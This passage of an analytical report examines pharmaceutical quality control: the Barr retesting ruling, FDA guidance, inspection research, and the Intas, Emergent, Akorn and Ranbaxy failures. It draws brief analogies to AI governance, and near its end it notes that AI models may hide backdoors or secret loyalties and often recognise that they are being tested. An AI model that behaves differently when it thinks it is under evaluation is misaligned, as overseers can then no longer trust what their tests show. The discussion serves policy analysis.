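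The company's procedure must also set in advance the point at which retesting ends, and if the results are still unsatisfactory then, the company must reject the batch. Wolin declined to set a number of retests for every case. He did rule out releasing a batch when only half or two-thirds of its tests passed, and in a footnote based on an FDA inspector's testimony, he suggested that seven passes out of eight might be enough. The opinion gives no statistical derivation for that figure, but the statistician Lynn Torbeck concluded in *Out-of-Specification Sample-Size Confusion* that it "may be as good as any".

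Wolin was stricter about taking a new sample from the batch. He required a company to have evidence that the first sample was unrepresentative, unless the official standard provided for resampling. He also restricted outlier tests, which are calculations that identify a result unusually far from the others. The US Pharmacopeia allowed them for biological tests, whose results vary a lot, but did not mention chemical tests, and Wolin interpreted that omission as a prohibition.

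Testing more tablets after a failure can be misleading, as one batch of aspirin with codeine shows. One of the first ten tablets contained only 64.8% of the intended codeine, below the absolute minimum of 75%. Barr tested fifty more, all of which passed, and released the batch. But even if one tablet in a hundred were bad, fifty tablets would all pass about 60% of the time. The fifty passes were therefore weak evidence that the batch was sound, and Barr had no reason to think the first ten were unrepresentative. Wolin ordered Barr to recall the batch.

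The judge ordered the recall of 12 of the 15 batches the government had challenged. He stopped Barr from distributing 24 products until it validated them, and let it keep selling another 15 under conditions while it validated those. He refused to shut the company down, because it had recently improved a great deal. One of the batches he did not order recalled had failed several tests, but Barr had investigated thoroughly and found that analysts had not followed the testing procedure.

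Wolin also recorded in the opinion, without criticism, that Barr's executive vice president of operations was responsible for the performance of the quality assurance department. He did object that the employee who gave final approval to failure investigations had no scientific background or training.

This was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, but it influenced inspections well beyond Barr. According to Pink Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*, FDA sent its district offices a summary of the decision and added relevant parts to its guide for inspecting laboratories that August.

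### FDA's current guidance

FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) keeps much of Wolin's approach. The guidance is not binding, but the regulations require manufacturers to investigate a failing result and to reject a batch that fails its specification.

The investigation has two phases. In the first, the analyst keeps the tested solutions if possible and tells a supervisor, who checks the method, the raw data, the calculations and the instruments without assuming a cause. They might run the same solution again to check whether the instrument malfunctioned. The company may invalidate the result only if it has observed and documented an event in the test that can reasonably explain the result, not just because it thinks the analyst probably made a mistake.

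If there is no clear laboratory error, the quality unit leads a second phase of the investigation that also covers production. This may include retests, preferably by a second analyst who is at least as experienced as the first. The company should set the maximum number of retests in advance and must not change it in response to the results. The investigation continues even if the batch is rejected, because the same fault may have affected other batches.

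FDA also wants the quality unit to see every individual result. A first result of 89 and retests of 90 and 91 average 90, which passes, but the retests tend to confirm that the batch is weak. Results of 80, 85 and 105 have the same average but suggest that the measurements may be unreliable. FDA cites the Barr ruling and says that a company should not use a statistical outlier test to invalidate a chemical result, because the test cannot identify what caused the result.

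A quality unit may still release a batch after a failing result that nobody can explain. In FDA's example, the first result is 89.5%, below the 90% minimum, and seven retests fall between 98.8% and 99.1%. The investigation finds no laboratory error, the production records are normal, the process has a good history, and the other tests agree with the retests. The unit might reasonably conclude that the first result was wrong. Seven of the eight results pass, as in Wolin's footnote, but FDA also relies on the other evidence and does not offer the ratio as a rule.

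The guidance also recommends caution with low results that pass, since the factory may have put in too little of the active ingredient, or the tablets may fall below the limit before they expire. But the duty to investigate a test result begins when it falls outside the specification. If a laboratory error gives a weak batch a result of 99%, well within the specification, there may be nothing to prompt anyone to look for the error.

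## Does the regime improve medicines, and what does it cost?

Good manufacturing practice probably makes medicines safer, but nobody has measured how much of the benefit comes from the quality unit's veto. The best studies examine government inspections and suggest that a factory's own controls weaken without outside checks. The drawbacks are easier to see, especially when a factory that supplies half a country's stock of a cancer drug has to stop production.

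### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Every legal manufacturer must have a quality unit, so researchers can't compare companies that have one with companies that don't. Comparing medicines before and after the American rule took effect in 1979 wouldn't help much either, because the better companies probably had such units already and a lot else about drug making changed in the same years.

Rejections also leave little evidence of whether they prevented harm. If the unit rejects a batch of painkillers because the blending time was ten minutes short, nobody takes the tablets, so nobody learns whether they would have hurt anyone. A company can count its rejected batches, but a high count could mean that the unit is strict or that the factory is poorly run.

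Researchers therefore rely on records from outside the company, such as FDA inspections, recalls and reports of harm to patients. These records can show whether a factory has problems, but rarely what its quality unit did about them.

### What inspections show about internal controls

In *Decay, shock, and renewal* (2012), Anand, Gray and Siemsen used FDA inspection records to track whether staff at drug factories around the world kept to the routines that maintain quality. Adherence tended to decay over time. This tendency was widespread, though its extent varied a lot between factories, and FDA inspections halted it. Anand told the University of Illinois News Bureau that products become less consistent when adherence slips.

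Factories that supply the United States must have quality units, and their routines decayed anyway, which is somewhat discouraging for anyone who hopes to rely on an internal check. But the study measured compliance, and a factory can break a rule without making a bad tablet. We also can't tell from it how much faster the routines would have decayed without quality units.

A later study, *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017), linked inspections to defective products, although the products were medical devices. It used seven years of data and a statistical model to estimate a plant's recall hazard (its rate of recalls at a given time). A bad inspection reliably predicted later recalls when the investigator was new to the plant, but not when the same investigator returned.

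The recall hazard was also higher at plants that saw the same investigator again. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* reports an increase of 21% at the second inspection and 57% after the third. Ball told Outsourcing-Pharma that the risk rose regardless of the inspection result, which he took as a sign of possible complacency (*Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate*, 2017). He and his colleagues suggested rotating investigators.

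The larger figure is less certain. According to the paper's *Online Appendices A and B*, 1,570 of the 4,767 inspections were repeat visits, but only 285 were an investigator's third or later visit to the same plant. FDA might also send investigators back to plants they know to be troublesome, in which case some of the extra recalls would be due to the plant. Still, if a few visits can make an outsider less alert, the risk is probably greater for a quality unit that works with the same colleagues every day.

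Advance notice also affects what inspectors find. FDA has traditionally inspected American drug factories with little or no warning but given those in India and China weeks or months of notice. *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (Ball, 2025) describes a working paper on a recent pilot programme in which FDA inspected Indian factories unannounced. Compared with earlier, announced inspections of the same factories, the unannounced ones had nearly 250% higher odds of the worst outcome, which FDA calls "official action indicated". If 10% of announced inspections ended that way, for example, about 28% of unannounced ones would.

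The researchers compared each factory with itself, so differences between companies can't explain the gap. But the unannounced visits came later, so conditions may have worsened or investigators may have become stricter. If advance notice is the main explanation, the factories were hiding problems that their own quality units could have seen on any ordinary day.

### Generic drugs from India and the United States

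The closest evidence on harm to patients comes from Noh and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Ball. They compared generic drugs, the cheaper versions that other companies may sell once a patent has expired. The drugs in each comparison had the same active ingredient, came in the same form and were taken in the same way. Since these drugs are equivalent in design, Ball argues, a difference in safety most likely comes from how the companies made them.

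The researchers used drug labels to trace each product to its factory, then linked the factories to FDA database reports of serious adverse events, such as hospital stays, disabilities and deaths. ConsumerAffairs' *Not all generic drugs have the same quality, study finds* puts the sample at 2,443 matched drugs from the United States and emerging economies. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Generic drugs from India linked to more severe adverse events* that drugs made in India had a 54% higher rate of serious adverse events than their American equivalents, after the researchers allowed for the amount sold and other factors. The difference was mainly in older drugs, which have thinner profit margins.

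A report in the database doesn't establish that the drug caused the event. Ball argues that errors in the data should be random, and that random errors would make a real difference harder to detect. That is a good answer for random errors but not for systematic ones. If doctors or companies report problems more readily for one group of drugs, some of the 54% could come from that difference in reporting.

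The study also doesn't test whether quality units work, because section 211.22 applies equally to factories in both countries. Its results do suggest that requiring a quality unit is not enough to make factories equally good. Wages, suppliers, equipment and inspection style all differ between the two countries, and any of them could affect quality.

### What the citation counts mean

FDA publishes yearly counts of the rules that its investigators cite. The most frequently cited provision for drugs is section 211.22(d), which covers the quality unit's written procedures. RAPS's *FDA official details top GMP violations cited in inspection reports* gives an FDA investigator's count for fiscal year 2024. GMP Insiders' *FY 2025 FDA Inspection Observations* gives the count for fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025, and FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* gives the inspection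 totals.

| | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of 211.22(d), quality unit procedures | 184 | 243 |
| Citations of 211.192, investigation of discrepancies | 116 | 164 |
| FDA drug quality inspections | 972 | 1,248 |
| Citations of 211.22(d) per 100 inspections | 19 | 19 |

Citations of paragraph (d) rose by almost a third, but inspections rose by roughly as much, so the number of citations per inspection barely changed. This rate is approximate because, according to FDA's *Inspection Observations*, the citation counts leave out forms that investigators prepare by hand, and the citation and inspection figures may not cover exactly the same factories.

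These citation counts do not measure harm. A citation of paragraph (d) adds one to the count whether it is for a missing procedure that affected no medicine or for the wholesale destruction of records. The citations are also investigators' observations, made before FDA reaches a final decision about a factory. FDA chooses factories for routine inspection partly by risk, so the inspected factories are not a random sample.

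Inspection results by country show how misleading such figures can be. In fiscal year 2025, 21.6% of inspections in the United States ended in the worst outcome, compared with 17.9% in India and 8.0% in China. If these rates reliably measured danger, American factories would be the most dangerous of the three, which is hard to reconcile with the findings of Noh and colleagues. Foreign factories have usually received advance notice of inspections, which may explain part of the difference.

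Warning letters are a more selective measure, because FDA sends them after reviewing the inspection and the company's reply. Bioprocess Online (2025) counted 54 citations of section 211.22 in that year's letters, for weaknesses in the quality unit's authority or responsibilities.

Defects in medicines already on the market are closer to what matters to patients. Companies must tell FDA about significant quality problems in most approved drugs within three working days. The agency received 4,059 initial reports in fiscal year 2025, 4% more than the year before. About 35% concerned packaging and 13% contamination or sterility. The quality unit missed these problems or they developed after release. But the count depends on companies reporting honestly, so a rise could result from better reporting.

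### Intas and the cisplatin shortage

A drug maker pays for its quality staff and laboratories, for stock held in quarantine, and for every batch it rejects. Patients can also face shortages if a factory stops production and nobody else can make enough of the medicine.

On 22 November 2022, FDA investigators began inspecting an Intas Pharmaceuticals factory near Ahmedabad, India. About 150 metres away, they found a truck waiting for clearance to leave, loaded with plastic bags of shredded and torn documents. With help from Intas employees, they pieced together some of the scraps and identified original test records for tablets sold in the United States. FDA's December 2022 inspection form describes "a cascade of failure" in the quality unit's oversight of these documents.

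FDA's *Warning Letter 320-23-20* (2023) describes an analyst who poured acetic acid into a bin containing weighing slips. A colleague reported this to laboratory managers on the day the inspection began, but the company did not open an investigation into the destroyed records for another six days. An analyst also admitted weighing samples from the same batches several times and not reporting every result. Barr Laboratories, by contrast, had kept its failing results, so a judge could later read them.

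The problems extended to injectable cancer drugs. Intas monitored the areas where it filled vials by counting colonies of microbes on sample plates. For a batch of carboplatin, an analyst counted two merged colonies as one, although the written procedure said to count them separately. A laboratory instrument later identified two different species. The company had recorded no results above its action limit in the cleanest areas for almost three years. The first violation listed in FDA's letter is of section 211.22, because the quality unit had failed to exercise its responsibility.

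The Intas factory closed, which Erin Fox of the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists told BioSpace could have contributed greatly to the 2023 shortage of cisplatin and carboplatin (*Cancer Drug Manufacturer Intas Slapped with FDA Warning Letter*). She said Intas had supplied about half of the cisplatin and carboplatin used in the United States. In May 2023, FDA announced that it would import cisplatin from Qilu, a Chinese manufacturer.

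In a letter to Intas dated 2 June 2023, FDA placed the factory under an import ban because it could not trust the factory's controls. The ban allows the agency to refuse the factory's drugs at the border, but FDA exempted 25 medically necessary products, including cisplatin and carboplatin, because of the risk of shortages.

In return, Intas had to hire an independent party to review the records and test results for each batch and certify it. This reviewer was somewhat like a second quality unit, but it could not block a release. Intas could release a batch first, and the reviewer then had up to 45 days to certify it. If the reviewer found a serious problem with a released batch, it had to make sure that FDA was told within three working days, by which time some patients might already have received the drug. The conditions were stricter for batches already made but not yet distributed, which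 an independent laboratory had to test in triplicate.

Quality rules don't deserve all the blame for the shortage. One factory probably should never have supplied half of a country's cisplatin. A quality unit that did its job might also have found the problems earlier and with smaller losses, because rejecting a batch means losing only that batch, while false records cast doubt on everything a factory has made.

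Intas had problems at other factories too. At a second, staff who inspected vials by eye had been altering their defect counts since 2021 to keep batches within the limits, according to FDA's *Warning Letter 320-24-12* (2023). At a third, which FDA inspected in September 2025, a quality assurance employee had asked a software supplier to change batch records without the changes appearing in the audit trail, the automatic log of changes. One change altered who was recorded as having dispensed an ingredient. Intas replied that the changes only corrected inaccuracies, but FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-57* (2026) calls the response inadequate.

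### Why buyers do not pay for quality

Janet Woodcock, who ran FDA's drug centre for many years, and the economist Marta Wosinska argued that drug makers underinvest in quality because buyers cannot see it and so do not pay for it. Ball made much the same case to the Senate. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 greatly reduced the cost of medicines by making generics easier to sell. FDA checks that a generic is equivalent in design to the original, and buyers then assume all versions are equally well made.

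Suppose two companies sell the same injection for $10 a vial. One spends $7 on each vial. The other spends $9, because it has newer equipment and enough quality staff to investigate every failed test. Hospitals can't tell the vials apart, so they buy on price. If the first company cuts its price to $8.50, it still makes a profit, while the second must sell at a loss, give up the product or spend less on quality.

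In this kind of market, a quality unit is an expense with no visible return. When it rejects a batch, the company loses that batch, and customers don't pay more for the next one. The law limits how much a company can cut spending on quality, but only where inspectors can detect the cuts. This argument fits the finding that the gap between Indian and American drugs was larger among older generics, which have the thinnest margins.

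Ball wants FDA to require drug labels to show the country of manufacture and a quality rating of up to five stars. The agency already has the data on factories but treats their locations as confidential. In a working paper, he and his colleagues tested the idea on thousands of consumers and pharmacists. When the labels showed only the country, people strongly preferred American drugs to Chinese or Indian ones. When the labels also showed ratings, they preferred a five-star Indian or Chinese drug to a three-star American one.

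That is encouraging, but choosing between labels in an experiment is different from buying chemotherapy for a chain of hospitals on a fixed budget. The ratings would also depend on FDA's own information about factories, so a factory that can look better for an announced inspection may be able to earn a better rating the same way.

### Exceptions to import bans

Drug shortages also put pressure on the regulator, and Intas is one of many cases. ProPublica found in 2025 that FDA had let more than 20 foreign factories keep shipping some products to the United States after banning their other drugs. Since 2013, these exemptions have covered more than 150 drugs or ingredients, including antibiotics, anti-seizure drugs and chemotherapy.

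FDA says it made the exceptions to prevent shortages and required extra testing with outside oversight. Each decision may well have been right, because a patient with cancer could be worse off with no cisplatin than with cisplatin from a factory that kept poor records. But FDA didn't regularly test the exempted drugs itself or actively monitor complaints about them, so it had little basis for knowing whether its decisions were right. ProPublica counted more than 600 complaints about exempted drugs from three factories. FDA cautions that such complaints may have nothing to do with the drug, and without further study nobody can say how many patients the drugs harmed, if any.

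The agency also told hardly anyone about the practice. It first mentioned it to Congress in 2024, in a footnote in a 25-page report. Woodcock, who supervised the officials who made these decisions, told ProPublica that FDA believed the drugs were safe and "didn't have to make it a public thing". The secrecy worsened the problem that she and Wosinska had described, because a hospital could not avoid vials from a banned factory, or pay more for others, without knowing which vials came from that factory.

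Exemptions can last for years. ProPublica's *Intas Pharmaceuticals Limited*, a page about the first factory, lists seven products that were still exempt in November 2025, including cisplatin and carboplatin, down from the original 25. Intas told ProPublica that it had invested millions of dollars in upgrades and new staff, and that it never shipped some of the exempted drugs because FDA had found other suppliers.

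FDA investigators returned to a Sun Pharma factory in India in June 2025, 11 years after a first alarming inspection, and found nearly the same faults, including dirty equipment and impurities in injectable drugs. FDA kept its import ban on the factory in place but, ProPublica reported, continued to let the company ship the products it had exempted from the ban. A ban is less of a threat to a company whose drugs patients depend on, so its managers have less reason to fear the consequences of ignoring the quality unit.

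## Why have quality units failed to stop bad batches and false records?

Managers can overrule a quality unit or leave it without enough capable staff. Other employees can keep information from it, and its own members can lie. At Emergent BioSolutions, which made COVID-19 vaccines, staff rejected batch after batch but could not make the factory fit to produce good ones. At Akorn, a generic drug maker, the head of quality approved an FDA filing that relied on false data. In both cases, people outside the quality unit's chain of command exposed the worst problems.

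### Early warnings at Emergent

In 2020 Emergent agreed to make the bulk ingredient for two vaccines, Johnson & Johnson's and AstraZeneca's, at its Bayview factory in Baltimore. The vaccines used different viruses to carry genetic material into the patient's cells, so a trace of one vaccine in the other could ruin a batch.

*The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), by the Democratic majority staff of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, is the fullest account. The staff had a political reason to blame the Trump administration, which had given Emergent its contract. But they relied largely on emails and audits from Emergent, its clients and the government, and put many of those documents online.

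On 1 April 2020, BARDA, the federal agency that funds vaccines for emergencies, reported "substantial evidence" that Emergent's Bayview factory was breaking GMP rules, and listed inadequate oversight by the quality unit among the problems. FDA inspected the factory that month and found that Emergent had not trained employees for their particular jobs or adequately separated work areas to prevent mix-ups. The government awarded Emergent the $628 million contract anyway, on 24 May. On 11 June, FDA told the company that it was not "ready to support commercial operations".

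Sean Kirk, who ran manufacturing at Emergent, emailed the head of quality that this was "deeply concerning" and demanded, "Fix this." When another executive asked whether the quality group had room to improve, Kirk called that "a huge understatement" and said he had been warning senior executives for a few years. He told the chief executive that Emergent had been able to "navigate" its clients' audits but that the state of its quality systems kept him up at night. Four weeks later, he assured AstraZeneca that he was confident in those systems.

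Kirk was pressing the quality unit to improve, whereas the usual worry is that a head of production will press it to be less strict. He still helped to sell the factory's capacity before the unit had improved. In July, Emergent finalised agreements worth $482 million with Johnson & Johnson and $174 million with AstraZeneca. A second BARDA audit that summer produced three "critical" observations, on the quality unit, microbial contamination and the integrity of electronic records. Production for AstraZeneca began before the end of July.

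The quality unit had no veto over most of these decisions. It could have refused to approve a cleaning procedure, for example, but section 211.22 gives it no say in whether the company signs a contract or promises a delivery date. In September, Bayview's senior director of quality wrote "Our risk is high!" in notes for an FDA visit, as a warning to executives who had already sold the batches.

The clients also went ahead despite warnings. Johnson & Johnson's staff visited the plant in October, less than two weeks before production was due to start, and listed mould, floor damage and overcrowded equipment. In November, an outside consultant told Emergent "very loudly" that some of its work did not comply with GMP. Three days later, Johnson & Johnson's executives agreed to proceed, although their own compliance director had reminded them of the risks.

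### Many rejected batches

The batch veto was used often once production started. Between July 2020 and April 2021, Emergent started 59 batches for AstraZeneca, of which 18 were aborted (stopped partway through) or rejected (refused after processing). Johnson & Johnson aborted or rejected 13 of the 24 batches that Emergent made for it between November 2020 and April 2021.

Bayview lost 54% of its Johnson & Johnson batches and 31% of its AstraZeneca batches, though four of the AstraZeneca batches seem to have been stopped only to make time for changes to the factory. Both rates are well above 10%, the failure rate at which the judge in the Barr case agreed that a process needed revising. Checks on individual batches kept bad material away from patients, but they could not correct whatever was spoiling the batches.

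Much of the trouble at Emergent's COVID-19 vaccine plant came from basic lapses. Roll Call's *Executives defend quality control at troubled COVID-19 vaccine plant* (2021) cites a New York Times finding that equipment contaminated with bacteria spoiled millions of AstraZeneca doses in October and December 2020. AstraZeneca sent staff to help because Emergent acknowledged that its own team lacked the expertise to deal with the contamination. The AstraZeneca staff concluded that poor cleaning was part of the cause. AstraZeneca's chief microbiologist saw one worker without a hair net and another sitting on the floor, and Emergent's head of manufacturing operations complained by email that rubbish was piling up in the hall outside the production suites.

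That summer, Emergent had told the government that most of its temporary employees had little or no pharmaceutical experience. The company's head of global quality also changed twice between November 2020 and October 2021, and the senior director of quality at Bayview changed twice between August 2020 and April 2021. A Johnson & Johnson representative said it was hard to build a relationship with the site's head of quality because the person in the role kept changing. A new head also needs time to learn which problems keep coming back, and is probably in a weaker position to tell the chief executive that a production line should stop.

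Some of the new arrivals did warn of problems. On 19 December 2020 Mary Oates, by then the head of global quality, wrote to other executives that she was surprised by the extent of cross-contamination in control cells and by the company's failure to fix it. Eleven weeks later, Johnson & Johnson found the contamination that eventually shut the factory down.

AstraZeneca reported paying Emergent more than $21 million for the 18 batches that were aborted or rejected, so the client bore much of the cost of the factory's failures. These payments may have made it easier for Emergent to accept a rejection, but they also gave the company less reason to stop production and clean the building. According to the House staff, Emergent's senior executives received millions of dollars in raises and bonuses during the same period.

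### How Johnson & Johnson found the cross-contamination

On 5 March 2021, Johnson & Johnson got an out-of-specification result on a batch that Emergent had made in February, equivalent to about 15 million doses. Further tests showed that the batch contained the virus from AstraZeneca's vaccine. A company representative blamed Emergent's staff for failing to decontaminate and dispose of waste properly.

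Johnson & Johnson was testing the material because it owned the vaccine, and American rules leave the release decision to the owner, not the contractor. Its staff did not depend on Emergent's managers for pay or promotion. The contamination was also easier to find than the contaminant in the blood thinner heparin in 2007 and 2008, which somebody had apparently designed to pass a test.

Emergent told AstraZeneca and the US health department about the cross-contamination on 26 March, three weeks after the first failing result. When BARDA sent questions about the cause, a senior Emergent executive suggested a reply that answered none of them and promised that details would come later through Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary. In April the government ended production of AstraZeneca's vaccine at Bayview and paused production of Johnson & Johnson's.

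*Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds*, a KFF Health News digest of press coverage, includes the New York Times' statement that no contaminated doses ever reached the public. The FDA eventually released about 180 million doses made at Bayview before the pause, after testing showed they were safe. Judged only on keeping bad medicine away from patients, the quality system succeeded, but it relied heavily on the client to do so.

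### The hold tags

A different kind of failure had happened a month before, when FDA visited Bayview to check whether Emergent had fixed the problems found on an earlier visit. Two containers of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine ingredient carried yellow "hold tags", which marked a potential quality issue with part of the batch. On 11 February 2021, Emergent employees took the tags off about an hour before the inspectors began their tour and put them back before the end of the evening.

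The evidence comes from an email that a consultant hired by Emergent wrote four days later. The consultant reasoned that since Emergent thought the tags necessary both before and after the visit, it had removed them "to avoid drawing attention" to the containers. This is an inference, but the consultant had observed some of the events and asked about the rest, and it is hard to think of an innocent explanation that fits the timing. The House Select Subcommittee found that the vice president of manufacturing operations knew about the removal, as did three senior people in quality: the quality assurance manager, a senior manager in quality systems and the senior director of quality.

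A hold tag is a simple form of quarantine that marks material the quality unit has not cleared. Removing the tags from these two containers for an afternoon deprived the inspectors of a reason to ask questions, and the people responsible for the tags let it happen. The removal did not necessarily put the material into a vaccine, and there is no evidence that anyone used the containers while the tags were off.

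The week before, Emergent had also refused repeated requests from Johnson & Johnson's quality staff to visit the site. The site's head of quality wrote that she would "prefer that we not add additional folks at this time".

Emergent BioSolutions' *Emergent Response to New Congressional Report* denies that the company knowingly misled FDA or its partners. It points out that Emergent invited FDA to visit when no inspection was required, that it often had clients' staff on site daily, and that Johnson & Johnson and Emergent themselves told FDA about the contaminated batch. These points could all be true of the year as a whole, but they don't explain what happened on 11 February, and the statement does not mention the tags.

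FDA found serious faults on that visit even without seeing the tags. Peter Marks, who ran the agency's centre for vaccines, later told congressional staff that Emergent was still not complying with GMP, that FDA had given it some leniency, and that he was "pretty certain" the company knew this. The leniency is understandable during a pandemic, but it weakened the argument of anyone in the quality unit who wanted to warn that FDA would shut the factory if conditions did not improve.

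The consultant's email became public only when the House staff released their report in May 2022, 15 months after the tour. Johnson & Johnson had its own quality people in the factory for part of that time, but its representatives were still alarmed by the news. According to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions …* (2022), one of them called it "a shift from capability to misconduct". Cleaners and trainers sent by a client can help a factory that doesn't know how to make a vaccine, but they do little good if the factory is hiding things.

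### How many doses were lost

The May 2022 report counted nearly 400 million destroyed doses, and the August update raised the total to 525 million.

| Doses (millions, approximate) | What happened to them |
|---|---|
| 240 | Aborted or rejected in late 2020 and early 2021 |
| 60 | AstraZeneca doses that expired after a long period in quarantine |
| 90 | Johnson & Johnson batches aborted or rejected after production restarted in August 2021 |
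| 135 | The remaining Johnson & Johnson batches made after the restart, declared unusable in 2022 |

Emergent disputes the May figure, and it has a point. Most of these doses never existed as finished vaccine. The House staff counted each lost batch as the number of doses it would normally yield, about 15 million for Johnson & Johnson, even if the factory stopped the batch early. Emergent also argues that quality control exists to find and reject out-of-specification batches. There may also be some double counting, because the 60 million expired doses include some made from a batch that had already been rejected.

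After months of repairs and two FDA investigations, Emergent restarted production, made 15 batches and lost them all. FDA had warned in June 2021 that staff were not fully following the quality unit's responsibilities, but it did not object when production resumed. European inspectors concluded in 2022 that contamination was still not under control. Emergent's best excuse is that it had to work quickly. A May 2021 memo from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis quotes the company's admission to FDA that a "sudden scale-up" to two vaccines had contributed to its problems, and Emergent later said it was compressing years of work into a few months. The rush explains the failures of 2020 much better than the loss of batches made in late 2021.

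### Akorn's head of quality

Akorn made generic injections and eye medicines. In April 2017 a German company, Fresenius Kabi, agreed to buy it for about $4.3 billion. Fresenius pulled out a year later, and Akorn sued to make it complete the purchase. Akorn's internal quality records became evidence at the trial, and the Delaware Court of Chancery's opinion of 1 October 2018 describes in detail what the people in charge of quality knew.

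Akorn knew of serious faults at its factories and left many of them uncorrected. Many of the faults its internal audit team reported were in data integrity (keeping records complete, accurate and safe from alteration). An outside consultant hired by Akorn also found that employees could change or delete electronic data. He testified that he would not expect failures so basic even at a company that made Styrofoam cups. While the company's sale was pending, Akorn replaced regular internal audits at several sites with narrower checks on whether staff had dealt with earlier findings.

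In August 2017, Akorn answered questions from the FDA about its application to sell azithromycin, an antibiotic. Its executive vice president for quality approved the response, and a court later found that he knew it relied on fabricated data.

On paper, this man had the standing that FDA's guidance recommends for a head of quality. He was a senior executive with his own department, and nobody had to overrule him or withhold information from him for the unit to fail. Auditors could tell him about false data, but he was the one who was supposed to act on it. A unit organised like this works only as well as the person in charge, unless somebody outside it also sees the audit reports and is willing to act on them.

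Fresenius learned of the problems from anonymous letters, which began arriving in the autumn of 2017 and alleged that Akorn was breaking the rules in developing its products. Fresenius passed the letters to Akorn. According to the court, Akorn decided not to investigate because it was afraid of what it might find, and instead had its lawyers monitor Fresenius's investigation. Fresenius used its contractual right of reasonable access to Akorn's staff and records to send in lawyers and technical experts, who found the false azithromycin data and pervasive weaknesses elsewhere.

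Fresenius was not a neutral investigator. Akorn's earnings had collapsed since the agreement, and Akorn argued that the buyer regretted the price and wanted a way out. The judge still ruled for Fresenius, because the violations were real and he estimated that they had cut Akorn's value by about $900 million, or 21%. The Supreme Court of Delaware affirmed the decision on 7 December 2018 (*Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG*). The $900 million figure measures what delays and repairs would cost the company's owner, not how many patients, if any, took a defective medicine.

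### Ranbaxy

At Ranbaxy, an Indian generic drug maker, the person who went to the authorities worked outside the quality unit. The company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges over adulterated drugs from two factories in India, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). The seven counts included selling adulterated drugs with intent to defraud and deliberately lying to the government, as Eban reported in *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling 'adulterated drugs'* (2013). Dinesh Thakur, who uncovered the violations, had been in charge of research information and product portfolios, according to Business Standard. He told the Associated Press, in *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* (2013), that the company had known about the problems and failed to correct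 them, which left him "no choice" but to alert the health authorities. He sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, and he received about $49 million. The docket number in the law firm Wiley's *Ranbaxy Settlement Signals Expansion of FCA Actions against Generic Drug Manufacturers* (2013) dates the suit to 2007, six years before it was resolved. FDA acted sooner, barring about 30 of the company's drugs in 2008 and accusing it of falsifying data in 2009.

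### Overruled, starved, bypassed or corrupt

None of these cases involves a manager openly shipping a batch that the quality unit had rejected. Such cases may exist, but overruling a rejection is plainly illegal and leaves a paper trail, so executives have good reason to avoid it. Ignoring the unit's warnings on matters where it has no veto is safer for them. Emergent's executives did this when they took on two vaccines at a factory whose quality systems they distrusted, and Akorn's did it when they left audit findings uncorrected. A body with a veto over an AI company's checkpoints could face a similar problem if executives had already promised a customer the new model by a certain date.

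Failing to staff a quality unit properly is also less visible than overruling it. Emergent's unit had all its legal powers throughout 2020 and 2021, but it lacked experienced people and a leader who stayed long enough to use those powers well. An inspector can cite a company for untrained staff, as FDA did, but a company that is slow to hire doesn't break the rule at any single moment.

A quality unit is bypassed when other people hide information it needs. At Intas, for example, analysts left some weighings out of the records the unit reviewed, although a more alert unit might have noticed that weighing slips were missing. Outsiders often find it hard to tell whether a unit was deceived or preferred not to look.

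Finally, the unit can take part in the deception. Akorn is the clearest case because its most senior quality executive was responsible. At Emergent, the three quality managers who knew about the tags may not have removed them personally, and they probably told themselves that the inspectors didn't need to see two doubtful containers. Having too few capable staff can easily lead to concealment, because a quality manager who cannot fix the factory before FDA arrives may be tempted to make it look better than it is.

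Giving quality units more authority would help with only some of these failures. A stronger veto would protect a unit from being overruled. More money and steadier leadership would have helped Emergent. None of these changes would have stopped Akorn's head of quality, and giving him more power might have made things worse.

### Who found the failures

| Failure | Condition of the quality unit | Who found it |
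|---|---|---|
| Emergent, cross-contamination | Inexperienced staff and changing leaders | Johnson & Johnson, by testing a batch |
| Emergent, hold tags | Three quality managers knew | A consultant noticed, and congressional staff made it public |
| Akorn, false data | The head of quality approved it | Anonymous letter writers, then the buyer's investigators |
| Ranbaxy, adulterated drugs and false statements | Management did not correct known problems | An executive in charge of research information |
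| Intas, destroyed records | Failed to oversee the records | FDA inspectors, with help from employees |

The last column partly reflects how these cases became known. Rejecting a bad batch usually doesn't lead to a lawsuit or hearing, so a list of famous failures will include very few such rejections. Emergent is an exception because the congressional investigation counted its rejected batches. The table is therefore poor evidence that quality units seldom catch problems, but better evidence of who catches the problems they miss or hide.

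These people had very different jobs, but nearly all of them could see the material or the records without depending on the head of quality for their careers. Most also had a reason to look closely. Johnson & Johnson's name was going on the vaccine, and Fresenius could avoid a bad purchase. Thakur eventually received a large reward, though he could not have counted on it when he first spoke up. The anonymous writers at Akorn may have worked in the quality department, but if so, they had given up on reporting problems through it.

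Outsiders found the contaminated vaccine much faster than the false records. Johnson & Johnson found the contaminating virus by testing a sample within about five weeks of the batch's manufacture. The civil settlement with Ranbaxy covered claims going back to 2003, five years before FDA barred its drugs. Anyone with a sample and the right test can find contamination, because it is physically present in the batch. Finding a false record usually requires comparing it with the original data, or hearing from someone who saw the original before it disappeared.

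## Can testing catch material that was made to pass?

A test can catch a disguised substitute if it measures something the cheater did not plan for. In 2007 and 2008, drug makers released contaminated lots of the blood thinner heparin because the lots passed the standard test, and the problem came to light only after a cluster of patients became sick. Anyone who tests an AI model for a backdoor or a secret loyalty faces the same difficulty, as well as a new one, because recent models often identify their situation as a possible test.

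### Why the heparin test missed the contaminant

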